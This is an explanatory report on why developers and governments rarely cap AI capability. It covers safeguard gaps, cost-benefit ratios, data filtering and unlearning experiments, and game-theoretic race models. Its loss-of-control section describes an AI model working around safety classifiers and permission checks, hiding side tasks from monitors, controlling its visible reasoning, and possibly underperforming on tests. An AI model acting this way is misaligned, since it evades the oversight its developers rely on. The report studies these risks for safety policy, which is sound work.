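# Barriers to capping AI capability when technical safeguards are missing

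## What a capability cap is and when it is the only option left

In AI safety, a capability cap is a deliberate limit on what an AI model can do. A developer can set one by not training a model, by training it less or on different material, or by removing an ability after training. Developers seldom do this. When they find a dangerous ability, they usually leave it in the model and add a safeguard, such as a filter, and there is little reason for a cap if that works. When no safeguard works, continuing development is more dangerous, which is a reason for a cap. But a cap that has to last until someone invents a working safeguard has no clear end date, which is one reason companies and governments give for not starting one.

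### One model, several kinds of limit

If a language model has learned enough biology to help someone design a pathogen, its developer could train it to refuse such requests or use a second program to block answers containing viral genome sequences. Both are technical safeguards, which reduce the risk from an ability without removing it. As Ma, Forzani and colleagues note in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), such measures constrain only what a model says, so anyone who gets past them can use the full ability.

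The developer could instead offer the model only to vetted virologists. This is an access restriction, which limits who may use a model or for what. The model would still have its biology capabilities, so a thief who copied it would get them too.

Under a capability cap, the developer leaves virology out of the training data, stops training before the model learns to design pathogens, or removes that skill later. Anyone who holds the model, including a thief, then has one that is bad at designing pathogens. Honest virologists lose out too, and most of the argument about caps begins with that loss.

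Pacing and pauses concern time. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, a company trains its next model, which is better at biology, a year later than it could have, and its safety staff spend that year on filters. A pause is a temporary halt to training or development above some level. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates how similar the two can be. It was written just after more than a thousand employees of frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest current capability) had called for pacing. If the law made companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, they would have none left for training, which would amount to a pause. If it instead required at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research,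 development would continue slowly.

The group's third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The group calls this option a cap, though it restricts one use of a model without changing the model itself.

Other authors use the word just as loosely. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) put output filters and the removal of pathogen design under one heading, "capability or feature restrictions". They add in a footnote that training a model on human ratings, the usual way of teaching it to refuse, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. So someone who argues for "capability restrictions" may not mean a cap.

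### Where a cap can apply

A cap can limit the computing power used for training (usually called "compute"), the training data, a model's autonomy and tools, or an ability the model already has. It can also govern whether the next model is trained at all.

Most proposals for governments start with compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats it as the main point of intervention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training while leaving today's safe applications in use. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes limiting the compute for both training and running models.

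A fixed compute limit weakens over time, though, because training methods improve. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to reach the level at which the leader stopped. A developer with a hundredth needs about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects these improvements to slow during a real halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments.

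Compute limits also miss small specialised models, because some can run on a laptop and no plausible limit would be low enough to cover one. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program for finding new drugs, and reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that the altered program, running on a 2015 MacBook, listed more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, some of them predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

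Filtering training data is a narrower way to limit capability. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and a developer could do the same with virology papers. If a model has already learned the subject, developers can try to remove that knowledge with "unlearning" methods. A growing number of experiments test how well filtering and unlearning work.

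Limits on autonomy and tools are a borderline case. O'Brien and colleagues describe models that may answer questions but not carry out tasks or set themselves new goals, and models without a web browser or a connection to other software. Under such limits, our pathogen model might be able to describe a genome but not order the DNA. A limit on autonomy is a cap if the developer never trains the model to act on its own, but not if the developer trains that skill and switches it off in the settings, because someone can switch it on again. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) still recommends starting with these limits, by cutting a system's tools and permissions down to what its task requires, because experts do not agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level they become dangerous. Without that agreement, a developer can't be sure which abilities to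 remove.

The only remaining option is not to train the next model. Developers can do this without knowing which ability is dangerous, but they give up everything else the model would have been good at.

### When restricting a capability is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every measure that hinders bad uses of AI hinders good ones too. They suggest judging a measure by two ratios. The first compares the stakes:

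$$\text{Value Ratio}=\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}}\times\frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

The second is about aim:

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio}=\frac{\text{share of misuses it catches}}{\text{share of good uses it catches}}\times\frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on good uses}}$$

(Their text at one point inverts the second ratio, but the version in the equation fits their argument.) The product of the two ratios simplifies to the harm a measure prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. If the result is above 1, the measure is worth having, leaving aside what it costs to run.

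Suppose virologists make 10,000 good uses of the pathogen model's knowledge of biology, each worth 1 unit, and one misuse would do 50,000 units of harm. The Value Ratio is 5. A filter that stops 90% of misuse and wrongly blocks 3% of good use has a Targetedness Ratio of 30, so the product is 150. Removing all the virology blocks all good use and all misuse, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product is 5. Removal is much worse than the filter but still worth doing.

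Suppose people learn prompts that get past the filter, so it blocks only 3% of misuse, along with 3% of good use. Its product drops to 5, the same as for removal, even though removal prevents all of the harm and the filter now leaves 97% of it. The product shows how efficiently an intervention prevents harm but does not measure how much harm remains, which matters a good deal if the harm is a pandemic.

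Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting capabilities is warranted when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and a targeted way to restrict the capability exists. By other measures they mainly mean those that act later, by reducing the harm or punishing whoever caused it. They also count filters and user checks as capability restrictions, so their argument covers much more than caps. In their toxin example, they recommend access through a controlled interface, a filter on toxic outputs, an approval process for legitimate researchers, and screening by the companies that synthesise chemicals, none of which is a cap.

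For a cap to be the only option left, the first condition must be stricter than theirs and require that filters, refusals and user checks fail too. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concludes that sophisticated actors can get around current technical safeguards, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that layering several flawed measures protects much better than using one. Defences outside the model must also be inadequate. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for far more work on such defences, partly because caps get harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. It cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

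Suppose the first two conditions hold but the third fails because the virology is so entangled with the rest of the model's knowledge that the only sure way to keep it out is not to train the model. The cap would then block, say, 10 million good uses of every kind instead of 10,000 questions about viruses. The Value Ratio falls from 5 to 0.005, and with a Targetedness Ratio of 1 the product is also 0.005. The harm would have to be 200 times larger for the cap to break even. It might be that large for a pandemic that kills millions or for the loss of human control over AI, but the decision now depends on an estimate of a disaster that has never happened, so people with different estimates will disagree about the cap.

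Anderljung and Hazell think a restriction can be justified even when it fails the third condition. Where a system's harms clearly outweigh its benefits, as with an app built to undress people in photographs, they welcome a restriction that destroys all of the system's value. Where the benefits are larger but the harm is still severe, they advise putting more resources into designing a targeted measure. That is sensible, but it takes time, and someone has to decide whether training continues in the meantime.

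Their framework also covers only misuse, which they define as intentional. It excludes disasters that an AI system causes without anyone intending them, and a targeted cap is even harder to design for those.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The calculations so far cover one decision-maker, but companies and states also have to consider what others will do. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The table below applies it to two AI companies, A and B, each of which either caps its next model or continues. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

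| | B caps | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B caps, A gets 3 by capping and 5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by capping and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by capping.

The outcome in the bottom right is an equilibrium: a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Either company would drop from 1 to 0 by capping alone. The top left is better for both but is not an equilibrium, since either company could move from 3 to 5 by continuing while the other caps. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks them from best to worst as continuing alone, mutual restraint, mutual continuation and holding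 back alone. Holding back alone is called unilateral restraint, meaning a cap, pause or delay that one company or state adopts without a matching step by its rivals.

Whether AI development has this structure is disputed, and the dispute is mostly about the 5, the payoff for continuing while the other company caps. If that payoff were 2, there would be two equilibria, because A would prefer to cap if B caps (3 against 2) but would still continue if B continues. Missing safeguards lower the payoff, because the company that gets ahead alone then owns a system it can't make safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence has this second structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushes ahead while its rival holds back raises the risk of human extinction from 10% to 50%, and few advantages are worth that. But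 each company acts on its own estimate of the payoff, and one that thinks the danger is imaginary will still put it at 5.

### Candidate barriers

Seven explanations for the scarcity of caps are worth testing against evidence. The first three would trouble even a developer with no competitors.

1. Lost benefits. A model without virology is less use to students and to scientists fighting disease, as Bernardi and colleagues point out. Delay has a price too, which depends on the hazard rate: the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of death at about 0.75% for an average person, and that of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worth it. Carlsmith thinks that easy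 to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

2. Difficulty of isolating a capability. If nobody can remove the dangerous ability without the useful ones around it, every cap is a broad cap.

3. No clear use for the time gained. Safety research by humans is slow. Safety research by AI is faster but needs capable models and a lot of compute, which a strict cap might forbid. Some advocates would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, and Carlsmith expects the biological routes to take more than a decade.

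4. Loss to rivals. In a race, each side gains by being ahead and so has a reason to accept more risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that caution costs a company most when being first is worth a lot. They concede that latecomers often do better in other industries, and describe their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

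5. Rivalry between states. A national law can bind every company in a country at once, which removes much of the fourth barrier at home and does nothing about developers abroad. Carlsmith also worries that democracies which hold back could lose ground to authoritarian governments.

6. Unverifiable compliance. Verification means checking from outside that a company or state is keeping to an agreed limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' reports on themselves are no substitute for it. Large data centres are hard to hide, but research on better algorithms is much easier to conceal.

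7. Legal limits on cooperation. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between rival firms to hold back output. Two companies that agreed to move from the bottom right of the table to the top left might have to defend the agreement in court.

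## Which risks have technical safeguards and which capabilities can be removed

As of late 2026, technical safeguards vary widely by risk. Developers have filters that stop most attempts at biological misuse and cyberattack, provided the model stays on their own servers. They also have training methods and monitors to guard against loss of control, but no way to confirm that either has worked.

### Biological and chemical misuse

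In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, and differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that it can't yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. So the public model has the dangerous ability too, and safety depends on safeguards that keep people from using that ability.

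Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, do most of that work. When a classifier detects hazardous biology, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the previous version, launched with almost all biology blocked. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through health and classroom questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left the model unusable for professional biology and drug development.

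Anthropic has difficulty separating beneficial biology from harmful biology because the two often look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier can detect the topic of a request but not its purpose. A virologist without special access therefore loses about as much from the safeguard as from a cap.

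Safeguards do not stop every attacker. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success, so a safeguard can stop 93% of attempts and still fail against about half of the attackers who make ten. The report's figures come from developers' tests of models released up to July 2025, and attackers' success rates had been falling.

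Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the larger gap. Their developers cannot monitor use, withdraw a copy or keep a classifier in place. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Nobody knows how to build a safeguard into an open-weight model that a determined user can't remove, so good protection on closed models may only delay misuse by some months.

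### Cyberattack

AI models have quickly become better at hacking. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to vulnerable test networks and told it to attack. The model carried out multi-stage attacks. Two years earlier, the institute found, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed both of the institute's simulated networks a month later. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other, which no model had completed before.

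According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most that Mythos Preview could turn the software flaws it found into working attacks and link these into a complete break-in.

The cybersecurity safeguards resemble those for biology. Classifiers on Fable 5.1 block risky requests with a wide margin, so they also block some harmless ones. By release, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical way past them, which is encouraging, though testers may have missed one. The company lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities because programmers need to find flaws to fix them, but attackers start with the same search. Nobody has a reliable way to limit that help to people who will patch what they find.

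### Loss of control

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah (not the journalist above), Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic considered a model that works inside a company and tampers with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

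Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to have the right aims. Developers usually train it on human ratings of its answers, but raters are inconsistent and make systematic mistakes, and they will find it harder to judge the model's work as the model becomes more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues plan to have AI systems help with the judging, but developers would then have to decide how far to trust those systems.

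The second line of defence is designed for cases where training has failed. Developers treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues warn against training the model on the monitor's findings, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

In Anthropic's September tests, monitoring inside the company caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception, but it would also have found none if the model had deceived its monitors well. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models the company had tested at completing side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its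 written reasoning, which monitors read. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after that summer's security incidents.

A biology classifier can screen for a particular subject. Misalignment is harder to screen for because a misaligned model could do harm while writing ordinary code or summarising an experiment. Nobody knows how to establish from a model's behaviour or weights what it would do once it could do more without being caught or stopped.

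### Removing knowledge before training

If safeguards fall short, the developer of our pathogen model could try a narrow cap by keeping virology out of its training data. A detailed public test of this approach comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. (Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

The researchers began with 24,453 biology documents that could serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and had a language model list the key terms. A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to be flagged and stayed in. The strict version of the filter removed the remaining 8.42%. For the last phase of training, the researchers also tried a milder version, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. This cut the share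 removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The researchers then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Each model trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biothreat tests, in which they could not compare the possible answers. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but the drop was smaller. They showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. All of these tests measure recall of facts, and even that is hard to measure. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone.

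Removing whole documents from training data is imprecise, since a news story about farming may contain one sentence on disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, trying to take out medical knowledge while keeping biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions and lost a little of its biology knowledge, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

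The effect of filtering grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford warn that this might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

Some developers already cap specialised biology models by leaving viral data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such filters last by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and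 without viral proteins. When predicting how mutations change a protein, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none.

Retraining the largest model on the data the researchers had left out restored its performance on viral proteins for at most about $80 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, over ten times as many as earlier methods could, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing it would cost less than $100 in computing.

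Suitable data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous one might be harder to assemble. So a thief could restore the virology in a filtered pathogen model, but only with expertise and the right data.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to pay to train a new one. The developer collects one set of texts on the dangerous subject and another on subjects worth keeping. Further training then changes the weights so that the first set produces scrambled activity inside the model while the second produces the same activity as before.

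O'Brien and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called circuit breaking, on the same 6.9-billion-parameter design. At first it seemed about as good as filtering, with slightly better results on multiple-choice biothreat questions, slightly worse results on the harder test, and a similarly small loss of general ability. Circuit breaking also made it harder for the model to use dangerous passages in its prompt, which filtering did not. But further training on harmless encyclopedia text, which a company might do for ordinary reasons, soon brought the biothreat knowledge back. The same training didn't have this effect on the filtered models.

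Other comparisons support this. Rathi and Radford applied a leading unlearning method to a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried a different method on models with 800 million parameters, targeting virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, each about 0.25% of the training text. A small amount of retraining reversed most of the effect.

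The likely reason is that unlearning hides knowledge instead of deleting it. Research reviewed in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) found that models learn to suppress the original knowledge with parameters that previously did little, and disturbing those parameters lets the knowledge resurface. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) warns that much of the information may remain in the weights, and that some methods make a model produce nonsense without cleanly removing the ability. Shah and colleagues called removal "elusive" in 2025, and the newer results are consistent with that.

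Roland and colleagues take a more promising approach by planning for removal from the start. During training, they steer what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module, a small block of weights that a developer can later remove. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training text, and required one training run instead of five. It worked better than filtering when half the text had no subject labels. Deleting a virology module before release would cap the model's capability, while keeping it for approved virologists would restrict access.

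### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

Weapons-related biology suits filtering because much of it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Removing those documents from the training data leaves the model few other places to learn the facts. Hacking depends much more on general skill. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks, and that its hacking abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. In July 2026 Anthropic similarly attributed Claude Opus 5's hacking skill to general improvement. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, notes that strong coding models may be able to automate both attack and defence.

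The experiment by Roland and colleagues does not contradict this, although cybersecurity was one of the subjects they removed. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and ordinary code stayed in the training set. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. A model that has never read a security paper may still notice that a program fails to check its input. To prevent that, a developer would have to make the model worse at understanding programs, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

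Dangerous biological knowledge may also become harder to separate from general biology. A model good enough at general biology might work out facts that its developer removed. The largest model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, so the results can't establish what would happen in frontier models. Roland and colleagues accept that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

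Misalignment is harder still, because it concerns what a model tends to do, not what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies. In studies they discuss, filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Bad behaviour can also appear without any text that describes it, so a keyword list would not catch the cause. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

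Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out stories about misaligned AI, or technical material on how developers test and monitor models, from training data. They expect their results to extend to this kind of filtering but did not test it. Even if it worked, a model would still have the planning, coding and persuasion skills that it could use to escape control, and those skills are much of what makes it useful.

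Narrow caps are therefore most feasible for biology, where safeguards on closed models are already fairly good. For loss of control, where safeguards are weakest, the only known cap is a broad limit on the whole model's capability.

### The inability argument

For years developers could avoid most of these problems because their models weren't good enough to do serious harm. Shah and colleagues call the formal version of this argument an inability safety case. The developer works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, chooses test tasks that require the same abilities, and sets a score below which the harm is implausible. A model that scores lower needs no safeguards against that harm. The argument holds regardless of what users ask for or what goals the model might have, even if someone steals the model.

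It also depends on the tests, because poor results may mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring out an ability. A low score would be even weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model could recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Anthropic reported no such behaviour when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but its doubts about how easily it can monitor the model apply here too.

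Even a sound inability argument covers only the model that the developer tested. In cybersecurity, the argument went from plausible to untenable in the two years between the beginner-level tasks and the attacks by Mythos Preview. In biology, Anthropic can no longer make the argument for known weapons and makes it only with some uncertainty for novel ones. For loss of control, Anthropic's April 2026 update relied partly on the claim that Mythos Preview did not have dangerous coherent goals, which is harder to test than a claim that a model cannot complete a task.

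A cap would deliberately keep a model unable to cause serious harm, so that the inability argument stays true. A developer might do this for virology by filtering the training data while the rest of the model improves. For hacking or loss of control, the developer would have to stop raising the model's general capability at some level until safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind plans to forecast when a model will cross each threshold and have the safeguards ready by then. That works if someone knows how to build them. Nobody can say when anyone will know how to build safeguards against misalignment in systems more capable than their overseers, so a cap for that risk would have no end date.

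## Formal models of races between companies

If a developer stops raising its model's capability until safeguards are ready, its competitors may carry on. Economists and philosophers have modelled this situation mathematically, and they disagree about whether a larger potential disaster makes companies more careful. Most of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about what a company expects its rivals to do if it slows down.

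### Winning by skimping on safety

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University that models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

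Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s and cost the team e. Against that, the team adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost balance:

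$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

The teams take full precautions, which is the maximum safety level of 1, once μ reaches en. A high μ means talent matters much more than corner-cutting. As μ approaches 0, the teams' precautions fall to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

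| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is narrow, the winner has to cut nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

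In some exceptions, more information or more teams lower the chance of disaster. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. In that case, at μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

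In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to the assumption that even the tiniest lead guarantees winning this race. (A journal published the paper in 2024 as *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*.) They made winning depend partly on luck and found that open information was then often safer than private information, because competitors who learn they are far apart compete less hard. Armstrong's result holds only when small leads decide the race. Emery and colleagues also let the losers' systems cause disasters, which made the race more dangerous because laggards cut more corners than leaders and each competitor relies on the others' precautions.

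No team in Armstrong's race model can decline to build, so the model cannot represent a capability cap. It also assumes that any team willing to go slowly can be completely safe, which fits a company whose safeguards work but take time. To represent a risk with no working safeguard, a model needs to let companies stop.

### Pacing when safety lags behind

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which two companies that care only about profit can slow down without being forced to, and examines when they would. The paper dates from September, the month in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing.

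Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A year of racing adds 1 to a firm's capability. A safety level, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once its capability exceeds that level, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

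Before any disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A-\beta B}$$

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profit at rate r.

Start with two equally capable firms exactly at the safety level. If both pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and there is no danger. For each unit of current profit, the whole future is worth

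$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but may end at any moment. A constant hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so racing is worth

$$R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

$$r-g(\alpha-\beta)\le r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda\quad\Leftrightarrow\quad\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

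The right-hand side of the condition is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh keep the same form of the condition by using an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

When α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, racing raises both firms' profits by about 20% a year. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), firms that pace give up half that growth, and pacing is worthwhile when the hazard is at least 0.10 a year. If safety advances at a twentieth of full speed (g = 0.05), they give up nearly all of it, and the hazard must be at least 0.19 a year for pacing to be worthwhile.

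Now suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the discount rate is 0.3. With g = 0.5, pacing is worth five years of current profit and racing is worth four. With g = 0.05, pacing is worth only about 3.4 years, while racing is still worth four. Slower progress on safeguards therefore makes racing worth more than pacing, even though racing is no less dangerous.

Missing safeguards therefore have opposing effects on restraint. They probably raise the hazard, which makes restraint easier to sustain, but they also lower g, which makes it harder. In this example, the fall in g raises the bar by 0.09. The bar can't rise much further, because it approaches α − β, or 0.20, as g approaches 0 and the cap becomes nearly permanent. The lack of an end date harms the firms only to a limited extent here, because they go on earning money from the models they already have.

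That is not much comfort, because two firms would do better to race at any constant hazard below 0.19, and a hazard of 0.19 means about a 61% chance of disaster within five years. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

### When firms would actually pace

The condition compares two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria that hold from any starting position and in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and safety level. They find two cut-offs for the effective hazard:

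| Effective hazard | With g = 0.5 | With g = 0.05 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Below 0.19 | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not |
| Between the cut-offs | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.475 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Above 0.475 | Pacing is an equilibrium, constant racing is not |

Below the lower cut-off, no understanding between the firms can last, because either firm can guarantee itself the value of a joint race by racing, whatever the other does. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

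The upper cut-off is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses α(1 − g) of growth but avoids β(1 − g) of damage from its rival. If its rival never slows, a firm that slows loses the same α(1 − g) without avoiding any of that damage.

Between the cut-offs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 if it slowed until its rival caught up and then resumed racing, and 0.3448 if it raced throughout. Slowing would lower its payoff by only 1.5%, but the firm would get nothing in return, so it races. Both firms would have done better if the rival had slowed too.

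*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant what they said, their companies are in something closer to the case with two equilibria, not a prisoner's dilemma.

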